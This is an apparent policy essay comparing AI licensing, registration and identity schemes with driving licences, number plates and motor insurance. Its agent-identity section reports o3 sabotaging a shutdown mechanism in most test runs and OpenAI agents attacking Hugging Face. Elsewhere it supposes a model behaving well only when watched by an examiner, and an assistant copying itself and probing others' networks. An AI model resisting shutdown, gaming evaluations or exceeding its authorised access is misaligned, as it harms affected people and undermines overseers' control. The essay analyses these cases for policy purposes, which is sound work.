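The exam is the weakest part of medical licensing as a test for AI. AI models have long been able to pass it, and researchers at Microsoft reported in 2023 that GPT-4 beat the passing score by more than 20 points on practice materials. A human candidate's good score suggests other abilities that the questions don't test, such as noticing that a patient looks ill, because people who have learned the medicine have usually spent years around patients. An AI can score well without those abilities. Stanovsky and colleagues' objection to benchmarks also applies here, since a model that answers an exam question correctly may fail when a patient words the same problem differently.

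Supervised practice in the actual clinic is much more informative. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, as a warning that a vendor's good results may not hold for a hospital's own patients. He also objects to reviewing models only before release because, he argues, the risk to patients depends on how a clinic uses them.

For AI, the equivalent of vehicle classes is a limit on what the system may do. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels, from giving information (A0) to managing care and adapting as it goes (A4). For licensing, the important step is from A2, where a person authorises each order the AI prepares, to A3, where the AI can act within limits without asking. They assign levels to tasks in a given workflow, so one system could be at A3 for renewing a blood pressure drug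 and at A1, which is advice only, for starting one. If the conditions that justified a level no longer hold, the clinic lowers it or suspends the action. This is more precise than a driving licence, which stays valid even when the driver is tired and on an unfamiliar road at night.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes two rival ideas of a medical AI licence that emerged in the autumn of 2026. The American Medical Association would authorise an AI system to perform a defined function, which it distinguishes from a licence to practise medicine. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model state law that would license a company as an AI provider. The company would get a provisional licence for two years, and a full one once its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider.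 If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, it would have to issue the provisional licence automatically on the company's sworn statement. Driving authorities do not issue learner permits automatically when their examiners fall behind. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the model law, but neither passed.

The futurist Sinead Bovell, in *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, would license AI agents that spend money, sign contracts or move assets, but not those that fill in forms or debug code. An issuer she nicknames BISA, after Visa, would verify the owner's identity and tie the agent's licence to that person, who would be responsible for what the agent did. An airline selling the agent a ticket would have to check that the licence was valid. A company with 100,000 agents would need to attach its corporate licence only to some of them, such as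 those that negotiate with outsiders or handle large sums. The issuer could revoke a licence for fraud and would shut down a hacked agent.

Bovell's licence would show who pays, much as a payment card or number plate does, but it would not test whether the agent is good at buying tickets. That may be enough for a wrongly booked flight, because the owner bears the loss and so has good reason to choose a competent agent. It is less satisfactory when the agent's mistakes harm strangers, which is largely why the state also tests drivers.

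### Utah's learner permit

Utah has gone furthest in practice. In October 2026 it let a company called Nolla Health use AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients must be adults with mild or moderate acne. They answer questions and scan their faces in an app, and the AI can choose only from a list of approved treatments that go on the skin.

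The stages look a good deal like graduated licensing:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review | Minimum length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every prescription, afterwards | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample, afterwards | Until the pilot ends |

Accounts of the Utah pilot differ. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two doctors approve each prescription in the first stage. In the third stage, a doctor checks 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the third-stage sample as weekly. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage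 covers about 500 more patients, rather than ending with the 500th patient overall.

To move up a stage, the company must reach 95% agreement with doctors, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval. Nolla tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot and says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations. Utah also tests products before admitting applicants. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, officials try out the product and attempt to make it misbehave, and outside reviewers with clinical and technical experience assess the proposal.

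Legally, though, Nolla has an exemption from licensing, not a licence. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the company signed, lasts 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement or approval of the technology. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania who has argued for licensing clinical AI, thinks the distinction matters little. After Utah's earlier pilot for repeat prescriptions, he said the state had given "something that is not human a medical license", as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

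The samples in the first stage are small. If doctors agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 89%. By a common rule of thumb, if none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 3%. With 600 patients, it could be as high as 0.5%. Either rate would be alarming for an acne cream. Starting with acne protects patients more than these counts do, because little can go badly wrong with a treatment from that list. Graduated licensing works in much the same way, by keeping beginners out of the most dangerous situations.

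The rate at which doctors agree with an AI also depends on how agreement is counted. Doctronic, the company in the repeat-prescription pilot, has run it since January 2026. In the first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals its AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second doctor reviewed any renewal the first did not approve, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. By Nolla's 95% standard, Doctronic's AI would fail on the first count and pass on the second. A third company, Legion, must exceed 98% over its first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says nobody knows whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for an AI that detects sepsis, as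 Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*.

Doctors may agree with an AI to protect themselves in court. In an experiment by researchers at Brown University, 652 adults read about a radiologist who was sued for missing a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A doctor who wrongly overrules an AI can therefore expect less sympathy from a jury, which may raise the agreement rate that regulators count as evidence of competence.

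Moving to sampling loses a lot of information. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and one is dangerous, a 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including it. The reviews of side effects will catch some of the dangerous prescriptions that the sample misses, but a patient whose rash was misdiagnosed as acne may stop using the cream without reporting a problem. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that Utah officials published on 24 November 2026. Under the draft, neither checking a sample nor checking after the patient has received the output counts as meaningful review. A system that acts without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Nolla's. Nolla's second and third stages would therefore remain an experiment and would not lead to a full licence.

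The stages can hold a company back. In November 2026, ten months after the Doctronic pilot began, a human still had to authorise every request. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board had recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter, but the pilot continued. Federal law could also be an obstacle, since a state can waive only its own rules. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

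### What a pass is worth after an update

A single driving test makes sense because people's driving changes slowly and, at first, mostly improves with practice. A medical AI system may not learn anything from its first 100 patients unless its developer retrains it. Retraining may make the system better on average but worse at something it used to do well, and its licence would be based on a test of the old version.

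Renewing a licence every year or two, as Bergman proposes, would be too slow for a model that changes every few weeks. It would make more sense to license a particular version for a particular task, and to treat each new version as unlicensed until it passes the same tests. Frequent retesting is more practical for AI than for human drivers, because a developer can run thousands of stored cases through a new model overnight. Supervised practice takes longer, so a regulator might reserve it for large changes, and return the AI to the previous licensing stage only if the stored cases show differences that matter. Someone other than the developer should hold those cases, or the developer may end up training the model to pass them.

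Nolla needs Utah's written agreement to change the methods and safety protocols in its proposal, though an ordinary model update may not count as such a change. The draft law would require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they were running. An investigator could then at least find out whether the version that harmed a patient was the one doctors had checked.

### Whom does a suspension punish?

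Taking away licences keeps some dangerous drivers off the road, though many banned drivers carry on driving, and the prospect of a ban persuades others to slow down. Drivers fear a ban partly because they need to get to work, and an AI system has no such need. Suspending its licence would probably change its behaviour only by giving the developer a reason to train it to avoid whatever led to the suspension. If a model did adjust its conduct to protect its licence, that could help, but it might behave well only when it detected an examiner.

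So deterrence has to work on the people and companies behind the system. Losing the agreement would be a severe penalty for a firm like Nolla, whose business in Utah depends on it. But a large developer that sells the same model to thousands of customers might be barely affected by losing one licence in one state. The Cicero Institute's bill would also weaken deterrence for individuals, because the doctor each company names as medical director would not be automatically liable for the AI's output.

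It is not yet settled who is liable when an AI in Utah's pilots makes a mistake. Even when Doctronic's AI decides alone, the prescription will name one of the company's doctors as the prescriber, Drug Topics (2026) reports, and the company has accepted that it and its doctors are liable. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says that courts have not decided whether a company in this position has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Under its agreement, Nolla cannot disclaim liability in its terms of service. Under the stricter November draft, anyone with the practical ability to configure, direct or disable an AI that acts before a clinician reviews its output could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider, and a patient could recover the full amount from any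 one of them.

Suspension stops harm more effectively with hosted software than with drivers. Every copy of a model shares the same faults, whereas one driver's crash is little evidence of how other drivers will behave, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can switch off all the copies at once. It can't do that with an open-weight model that clinics have already downloaded. Switching off every copy also takes the service away from every patient who relies on it, including those it was treating well. A regulator who would readily ban a reckless driver may hesitate to suspend a model over one bad prescription, particularly when a rural clinic that has lost its doctors relies on it.

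## How do number plates work, and could AI models and agents carry them?

A regulator can suspend an AI system, and an injured person can sue over it, only if they can find out whose it is. Vehicle law gives each car a number and records a name with it. It is usually easy to identify the company behind a powerful AI model, since few companies build such models. It is much harder to identify who sent a particular AI agent, because anyone can start thousands of agents and delete them minutes later.

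### Three records for one car

The manufacturer fixes a vehicle identification number, or VIN, to the car's body, and it stays the same however often the car changes hands. Since the 1981 model year, American rules have required VINs to have 17 characters. The first three identify the manufacturer, the next five describe the vehicle, the ninth is a check digit, and the last eight give the model year, the factory and a serial number. The check digit depends on the other 16 characters, so a computer can catch most typing errors.

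The number plate links the car to a person. In Britain that person is the registered keeper, who has to tax the car and is responsible for it but may not own it. Someone who buys a car on hire purchase becomes its keeper on the first day, while the finance company owns it until the last payment.

Proving ownership requires a separate record. American states issue a certificate of title, which names the owner and any lender with a claim on the car. The seller signs it over to the buyer. Britain has no such document, and its registration certificate carries a warning that it is not proof of ownership.

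Police mostly identify cars by their plates. An officer who looks up a plate sees the keeper's name and any report of theft, and roadside cameras compare passing plates with lists of wanted cars. Insurers use the VIN to check whether another insurer has already written the car off, and manufacturers use it to identify cars that contain a faulty part.

Access to keepers' details is sensitive. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private detective got her address from California's motor vehicle records. In 1994 Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which limits disclosure to listed purposes, such as law enforcement, court cases and insurance claims. Britain's licensing agency gives a keeper's details to anyone who shows "reasonable cause". Private car park operators rely on this to send millions of parking charges a year.

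Criminals defeat the system by cloning plates, which is easy because anyone who sees a plate can copy it. A thief with a stolen silver Golf finds another silver Golf of the same age and has its plate copied. When a camera reads the copy, the lookup returns the record of a taxed and insured car of the right model, and the fines go to the other car's innocent keeper. An officer who stops the car can check its VIN against the plate's record, but a camera can't, and some thieves replace the VIN as well.

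### A register of models

In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues proposed that governments register models somewhat more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A developer would tell the government about its model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the weights and the data itself. A developer that gave false or inadequate information could lose its registration.

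Hadfield also worked on a fuller version. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) adds the hardware, the security measures that protect the model, the results of any safety tests, and how the developer monitors the model after release. Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year, but would not have to run any particular test.

Hadfield explains that the threshold marks the point where governments stop knowing what companies are building, and she expects it to move. It is little guide to how dangerous a model is. A threshold still set at the level of GPT-4 would now cover many unremarkable models.

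Only the government would see most of the disclosures. Hadfield compares this with tax, where officials see commercial details that a company's competitors do not. The disclosures are meant to inform the state, which doesn't require publishing trade secrets. But independent researchers could not point out misleading entries if they couldn't see them. A file on every leading developer's methods would also attract spies. McKernon and colleagues would publish a searchable list of registered models, each with its own identifier, for buyers to check.

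Giving a model the equivalent of a VIN is only partly feasible. For an open-weight model, a registry could use a hash, a short string computed from the weights that changes if any weight changes. The hash would identify exact copies, but even a little further training would change it. Customers of a hosted model can't compute its hash because they never see the weights. As Hadfield notes, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has changed the model behind its interface, or which of its models handled a request.

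### How a registration becomes an off-switch

The 2023 proposal would make it illegal to use an unregistered model as well as to supply one. Hadfield takes this from employment and banking law, which require employers to check that new workers are allowed to work in the country and banks to check that business customers are properly registered.

Suppose one developer tells the registry that its new model can help design a dangerous pathogen. Officials ask about a rival's model, already on sale, find that it can too, and suspend its registration. Business customers' software checks the registry regularly, perhaps every time it sends the model a request. The next check fails, and the customers have to stop using the model or risk a fine.

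If the rival is a domestic company, a direct order to switch the model off would work just as well. The duty on buyers is more useful when the developer is abroad or refuses to comply, because the regulator can still reach the developer's customers. McKernon and colleagues expect the duty to work mainly between businesses, and see little point in prosecuting members of the public who use an unregistered chatbot.

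Every customer would also depend on the registry. If its servers failed, customers' software would have to either stop working or carry on unchecked. Web browsers faced the same choice when they checked whether a website's security certificate had been withdrawn. They usually loaded the page if no answer came, so an attacker could defeat the check by blocking it. A hospital would probably also want its software to carry on, at least for a few hours.

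Open-weight models are a bigger gap. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for its own use should have to check the registry. She thought the question could wait because open-weight models were much smaller than GPT-4, but developers have since released larger ones. Even if businesses had to check, a suspension would not stop a fraudster who already had a copy.

### The registers that exist

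The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act would have put the models behind services like ChatGPT in a public database. The final Act put high-risk systems there instead. The entries are public, except those on policing and migration. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models notify the European Commission, which publishes a list of the models.

A company may conclude that its system is exempt even though the system's use is on the Act's high-risk list. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that such companies should no longer have to register these systems in the database. Legislators restored the duty in a deal the following May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The resulting law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the duty but shortens the entry. The duty was worth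 keeping because outsiders might otherwise never learn that a company had exempted itself. The database will probably stay fairly empty until the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect.

China's registers look more like number plates. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration and display the filing number on their website or app. Public generative AI services go on a separate register, which held 346 services by the end of March 2025. A company that builds an app on a registered model goes through a simpler process. App stores help enforce the rules. Shortly before the generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store.

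| Register | What is on it | Who can read it | Who must check it before using a system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 proposal, with the 2024 additions | The most capable models | Government, plus a public list of registered models | Business customers |
| EU database | High-risk systems, and listed systems that the provider considers exempt | Mostly the public | Public bodies |
| Chinese registers | Algorithms and public AI services that could influence opinion | The public sees names and filing numbers, officials see the rest | App stores check in practice |

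The United States has no national register. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model above a set size and to share their safety test results, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would presumably prefer a register of developers. A registry could largely provide one by keeping a file for each developer that lists its models. The file could also record what the developer does with models it hasn't released.

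### A plate for an agent

A register of models can't show who sent a particular agent, because a million people may run agents on the same model. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design for agents, which came out of an August 2026 workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators.

The agent first registers with a third-party registry, which links it to its principal and issues a pseudonymous identifier. The identifiers are "pairwise", which in digital identity systems normally means that each business sees a different one, so a pharmacy and a bookshop can't combine their records to work out what one person has been buying.

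The registry also holds an agent profile, which lists the models the agent runs on and their evaluation results, the company that provides the agent, the principal, and what the agent is allowed to do and who approved it. The profile may also include a rough description of the agent's goals. A business that deals with the agent can ignore the registry, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile, such as proof of authority before a large transfer. A neutral third party can hold the most sensitive details in escrow and release them only through legal process after the agent has caused harm.

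Suppose an agent orders four laptops for £3,200 from an online shop that asks for an identifier on orders above £1,000. The registry confirms the identifier, and the shop keeps it with the agent's digitally signed order. Two weeks later the bank takes the money back because the card was stolen, and the delivery address is found to be an empty flat. The shop has no name to go with the identifier, so it goes to the police, who obtain a court order. The escrow holder then names the principal, a small design company in Leeds. The laptop order falls outside the company's agent profile, which allows stationery purchases of up to £200.

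The police now have someone to question, though not necessarily the thief. The company may have committed the fraud, or someone may have stolen the agent's credentials. A number plate likewise identifies the vehicle's keeper, who may not have been driving, but British law then requires the keeper to say who was. The investigation would have stalled if the shop hadn't asked for an identifier, or if the thief had registered the agent under a stolen name. If the shop had also asked about the agent's authority, it would have seen the £200 limit and refused the order.

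Thieves would find such an identifier harder to clone than a metal plate. An agent can prove its identity by signing messages with a secret key that it never reveals, so a thief can't copy the identifier just by watching a transaction. But the principal can copy the agent and its key together, and a hundred agents would then legitimately carry the same identifier. Hadfield and colleagues say that an identity system must track which agents descend from which, whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but their outline doesn't settle how to do this.

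They argue that companies could start using the design without a new law or public body, because the technical parts largely exist. OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a user give an app limited access to an account without handing over the password. A 2024 IETF standard lets software sign the web requests it sends. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group, Web Bot Auth, to build on this so that websites can verify which bot is visiting, and other IETF drafts deal with agents that act for a user. Drafts have no official standing. Anyone can submit one, it lapses after six months unless renewed, and many never become standards. A signed request would normally identify the company that operates the bot, but the shop in the example needed to find the principal. Hadfield and colleagues describe the work on agent standards as early-stage.

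### Which AI did it?

In *How to Count AIs*, Goldstein and Salib, with the law professor Yonathan Arbel, think that finding the principal solves only part of the problem. They imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out small open-weight agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the change.

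They distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action by an AI to a human principal, as a number plate or the August design does. "Thick" identity picks out a lasting AI entity with coherent goals of its own, so that the law can reward or punish it directly.

The article's case for thick identity rests on a comparison with employees. If a Wal-Mart worker goes on a killing spree, the law may hold Wal-Mart responsible, but it would be perverse to let the worker go free. The worker knew about the attack in advance and could easily have prevented it, while the company could not watch every employee all the time. AI agents also make decisions that no human reviews, and they adapt to disincentives and obstacles. The article therefore argues that a penalty that set back an agent's goals could deter it, whether or not the agent was conscious.

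A penalty works only if it reaches the right target. The article describes identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a court that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are equally happy when either succeeds, Anna will confess to everything so that Betty can carry on. The court therefore has to treat the twins as two agents if they have separate goals and as one if they share the same goals.

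Nobody knows where to draw these lines for AI. Copies of an agent may share one goal or compete with one another. Agents built on different companies' models may work as a unit, and an agent's model, instructions and memory may change gradually until nothing of the original remains. Observers can't read an agent's goals from its weights, and two agents may behave alike but have different goals.

### A company run by AIs

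To avoid drawing the lines themselves, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". AIs would run it, and its human owners would have to disclose their ownership. It could own property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits. One or more AIs would hold its master key and could issue limited tokens to others, for example to let one copy inspect network settings and another spend up to $100. A public registry would list the owners and the information needed to check signatures. The law would treat any action signed with a valid key or token as the A-corp's own, however many AIs were involved.

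This would provide thin identity for ordinary transactions. A bank that requires a valid signature knows that an owner is on file, and investigators can trace a token back to the master key. The scheme would help less in the article's own example, where an agent tries default passwords on a neighbour's router. The agent isn't making a contract, and the router won't require a signature. Investigators might be able to trace the householder's agents, but they might well fail to identify the one that nobody admits to running.

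The owners would normally have limited liability, so they could lose only what they put in. Someone could give a risky trading agent an A-corp with $500 in it and withdraw the profits as they came in. The article relies on courts to make owners pay personally when they underfund an A-corp or use it for fraud, and it leaves open the option of unlimited liability if experience shows more is needed. Hadfield expects that AI agents with legal personhood would have to hold assets or insurance, which would protect victims more directly.

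Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal, and the A-corp would hold both. The AI with the master key would therefore share wide powers only with AIs it trusted to pursue the same goals. If it chose badly, the A-corp would lose its assets to fines or internal theft and eventually fail. The surviving A-corps would be those that behaved like a single agent with consistent aims.

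That might work for a long-running business, but many agents have short tasks. A fine next year would not deter an agent whose only task is to book a flight for tomorrow. Selection also depends on failures, which are tolerable when they are bad bargains but unacceptable when one of them could kill thousands of people. The article also acknowledges that a human owner can take the A-corp's money out as dividends. An A-corp may then follow its owner's interests more than any AI's, in which case the main deterrent is the owner's ordinary liability.

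There is little evidence about what AI agents consider to be themselves. The article cites an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The model resisted less when its instructions mentioned shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when they read that no other copy of them existed. According to the article, this suggests that some models care about their copies. But the effect of saying "the machine" appeared only in o3, and small changes in a prompt can alter a model's behaviour for no obvious reason, as the tests by Stanovsky and colleagues showed.

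Hadfield and colleagues report that President Javier Milei's bill to create companies of this kind is before the Argentine Congress, and that Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026. They are more cautious than these politicians, saying that existing liability, property and company law may be enough and that legal personhood could help people shift blame onto an agent.

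### Unregistered agents, privacy and cost

Police can spot and stop a car without a plate, but an agent without an identifier can look just like a person using a web browser. Hadfield and colleagues cite a Cloudflare report that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, so a website can't assume that a visitor without an identifier is a person. Websites that demanded identifiers from agents would have to ask everyone else to prove they were human, which would inconvenience people and might reduce their privacy.

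An identifier also wouldn't help much against an agent that breaks in, because an intruder has no reason to show its credentials to the computer it is attacking. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, investigators eventually traced them to OpenAI without any such scheme. Identifiers are more useful at places an agent can't easily avoid, such as banks, payment companies and firms that rent out computing power. But Hadfield and colleagues warn that an agent shut out of ordinary banking could turn to cryptocurrency.

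The escrow arrangement protects privacy better than many vehicle registers do, if the law lets only a few people open it. The British parking companies show how a register that officials use to tax cars and catch offenders can also come to serve private businesses on a large scale. An agent register could reveal far more than a car register, since it might link a person to medical searches, purchases and legal enquiries. It should therefore record only who is responsible for an agent and what the agent may do. The businesses that dealt with the agent should keep the records of what it did.

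Arbel, Goldstein and Salib estimate that each check would take 100 to 300 milliseconds, using methods that already verify websites billions of times a day. Legal risk could be a greater burden. They suggest making businesses jointly liable if they fail to check an agent, which would be hard on a small shop that couldn't tell an agent from a customer. They also describe a lighter version, limited to areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. That would be a better place to start, because many of those businesses already have to verify who they are dealing with.

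EU law already requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to put its name and address on the system or its documents, and a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. But a shopping agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even if it did, the provider's name would only identify who made the agent, like the manufacturer's code in a VIN. A defrauded shop needs to know who is responsible for the agent's use, the equivalent of a vehicle's keeper.

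A court could often identify an agent's principal without a new registry by ordering the company that hosts the agent to hand over its customer's details. A registry would be most useful when people run agents on open-weight models on their own machines, but the dishonest ones are the least likely to register.

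## What does compulsory motor insurance achieve?

Legislators made motor insurance compulsory mainly so that crash victims would be paid. An injured cyclist can trace a car's keeper through its number plate, but a keeper with no savings can't pay the hospital bill. Compulsory insurance gets such victims paid fairly well, up to the amount of cover the law requires. The evidence that it prevents crashes is much weaker, and the best-known study found that it leads to more deaths.

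### Cover, proof and price

*Insurance Requirements*, a guide from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), lists the minimum liability insurance an owner must buy. An owner may instead deposit $75,000 in cash with the department or buy a bond for the same amount. The European Union's minimums, given in EUR-Lex's *Civil liability insurance for motor vehicles*, are far higher, and Britain requires unlimited cover for injuries.

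| | California | EU | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injury or death | $30,000 for one person, $60,000 per crash | €1.3 million per person or €6.45 million per crash | Unlimited |
| Damage to property | $15,000 | €1.3 million | £1.2 million |

The California figures took effect on 1 January 2025, replacing a limit of $15,000 per person that dated from 1967 (California Department of Insurance, 2023). The $5,000 that Massachusetts required in 1927 would be roughly $90,000 in today's money, about three times California's new minimum.

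Insurers in California report their policies to the motor vehicle department electronically. If the department has no proof of insurance for a car, it suspends the registration, and the owner may not drive the car or park it on a public road. European police can't stop cars just to check their insurance, but cameras can read the plates of passing cars and compare them with insurance records.

Insurers charge drivers more after a claim, a practice called experience rating. A driver in the EU can ask an insurer for a statement of claims over at least the past five years, and a new insurer must treat a statement from another member state like a domestic one.

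Some drivers stay uninsured even where insurance is compulsory. Every EU country must have a body that compensates people hurt by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. Britain's equivalent is the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers finance. Americans mostly rely on their own policies. Uninsured motorist cover pays people hurt by an uninsured or hit-and-run driver, and underinsured motorist cover pays when the other driver's policy is too small (Insurance Research Council, *More Drivers Are Underinsured on the Nation’s Roads*). Under either arrangement, insured drivers pay through their premiums for injuries caused by uninsured ones.

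### How many victims get paid

*Uninsured and Underinsured Motorists* (Insurance Research Council, 2025) estimates that 15.4% of American drivers had no insurance in 2023, up from 11.6% in 2019. The share jumped when the pandemic began. In 2023 it ranged from 5.7% in Maine to 28.2% in Mississippi. Nobody can count uninsured drivers directly, so the council compares how often people claim for injuries caused by uninsured drivers with how often they claim for injuries caused by insured ones.

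Every US state except New Hampshire requires drivers to buy insurance, according to the Insurance Research Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025). But these laws account for only a small part of the insurance that people hold. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) estimated that compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, compared with an average share of 12.9%.

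The uninsured share fell by a further 1.7 percentage points in states that checked for insurance when they registered a car. Asking for proof of insurance after an accident made no clear difference. Some people are also uninsured because they don't know they need insurance, and better checks at registration would catch them too. A quarter of British drivers aged 18 to 24 surveyed didn't know that insurance was compulsory, according to MIB's *New research shows young drivers most likely to be accidentally uninsured*.

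Insurance often doesn't cover the full cost of a serious crash. The council classed another 18% of American drivers as underinsured in 2023, meaning that they had insurance but caused injuries costing more than it would pay. In Colorado the figure was nearly half. According to a Cato Institute article, health insurers, disability insurers and taxpayers bear much of the remaining cost.

European law protects victims better. An insurer there can't refuse to pay an injured person because the driver had no licence or the car was in an illegal condition, and it must make a reasoned offer or reply within three months. If the insurer goes bankrupt, another body pays.

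### Does insurance make drivers careless?

The Massachusetts commission feared that people might take less care when someone else bears part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. Cohen and Dehejia looked for moral hazard in data from all 50 states and Washington DC for 1970 to 1998, a period in which most states made insurance compulsory.

Comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers could have misled the researchers, because people may buy more insurance where the roads are dangerous. So they used the insurance laws as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes how many people have insurance but doesn't otherwise affect the death rate. If deaths rose where a law had led more people to buy insurance, they could attribute the rise to the insurance. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for national trends, and they checked that recent changes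 in road deaths did not predict which states would pass a law. They found that deaths rose by 2% for each percentage point fall in the share of drivers who were uninsured.

The direction of this effect is plausible, but the size is hard to believe. Suppose 1% of drivers buy insurance because of a new law, and that they used to cause 1% of road deaths. For total deaths to rise by 2%, these drivers would have to cause three times as many as before. Even if they had been twice as dangerous as the average driver, the deaths they cause would have to double. They also tend to have few assets. A driver with $2,000 in savings who causes $200,000 of harm can lose only the $2,000, so the threat of a lawsuit probably wasn't the reason that driver was careful.

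The 2% estimate also fits badly with the rest of the paper. It implies that a law that cuts the uninsured share by 2.4 percentage points should raise deaths by about 5%. Yet when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, their main estimate was close to zero. They suggest that people who remained uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law, which offset the extra deaths. But the 2% estimate is based on the laws' overall effect on deaths, so it should already include any such offset. The discrepancy more likely comes from the years and control variables they used, since the figures on uninsured drivers start only in 1976. When they looked only at the years close to a law's passage, the 2% estimate shrank to about a fifth and could easily have been due to chance.

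The paper separately estimates the effect of no-fault laws, under which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries whoever caused the crash, and victims can sue only if their losses pass some threshold. Cohen and Dehejia found that limiting lawsuits in this way raised deaths by about 6%, which would mean an extra 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year if applied to the whole country. The published article, Cohen and Dehejia (2004), gives the same percentage. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether no-fault laws raised or lowered deaths.

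The National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the working paper, also published a summary, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), that put a different figure for no-fault laws into circulation, about 10%, or 5,160 to 6,450 deaths. The working paper's estimate for no-fault laws is 6%. Its 10% figure is the fall in deaths when the uninsured share rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much that share typically varies. The summary's death toll doesn't match 10% either. The two ends of the range are exactly 12.9% of 40,000 and of 50,000, and 12.9% is the paper's average share of uninsured drivers, so someone may have mixed up the numbers.

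Other economists studied whether the amount of compulsory cover matters, using data from 48 states from 1982 to 2006. They found that a 10% higher minimum was associated with about 1% more road deaths. Only ten states raised their minimums in that time, and only about a fifth of drivers carried the minimum. If those drivers caused a fifth of the deaths, the number they caused would have had to rise by about 5% to explain the overall increase, even though many of them probably never noticed the change in their policies.

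More convincing evidence of moral hazard comes from Israel, where Sarit Weisburd studied drivers whose employers chose their insurance. When an accident cost the driver $100 less, the chance of having one rose by 1.7 percentage points, or about 10%. This result is for accidents in general, and the effect on deaths may be smaller because insurance doesn't remove a driver's fear of being killed.

By contrast, *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention* (Jin, 2023), a more recent study using sensors, found that drivers didn't change how much they used handheld phones at the wheel when their insurance cover changed. Phone use made accidents more likely, but drivers didn't change it even when bad weather made it more dangerous. This suggests that some careless driving is habit, which neither insurance nor the fear of paying for a crash affects much. Compulsory insurance probably makes some people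 a little less careful, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many deaths result.

### How insurers reduce risk

Insurers can offset moral hazard by making bad driving expensive. In 1992 Quebec's public insurer began to charge drivers more if they had penalty points, and traffic offences fell by about 15%, according to Georges Dionne and colleagues.

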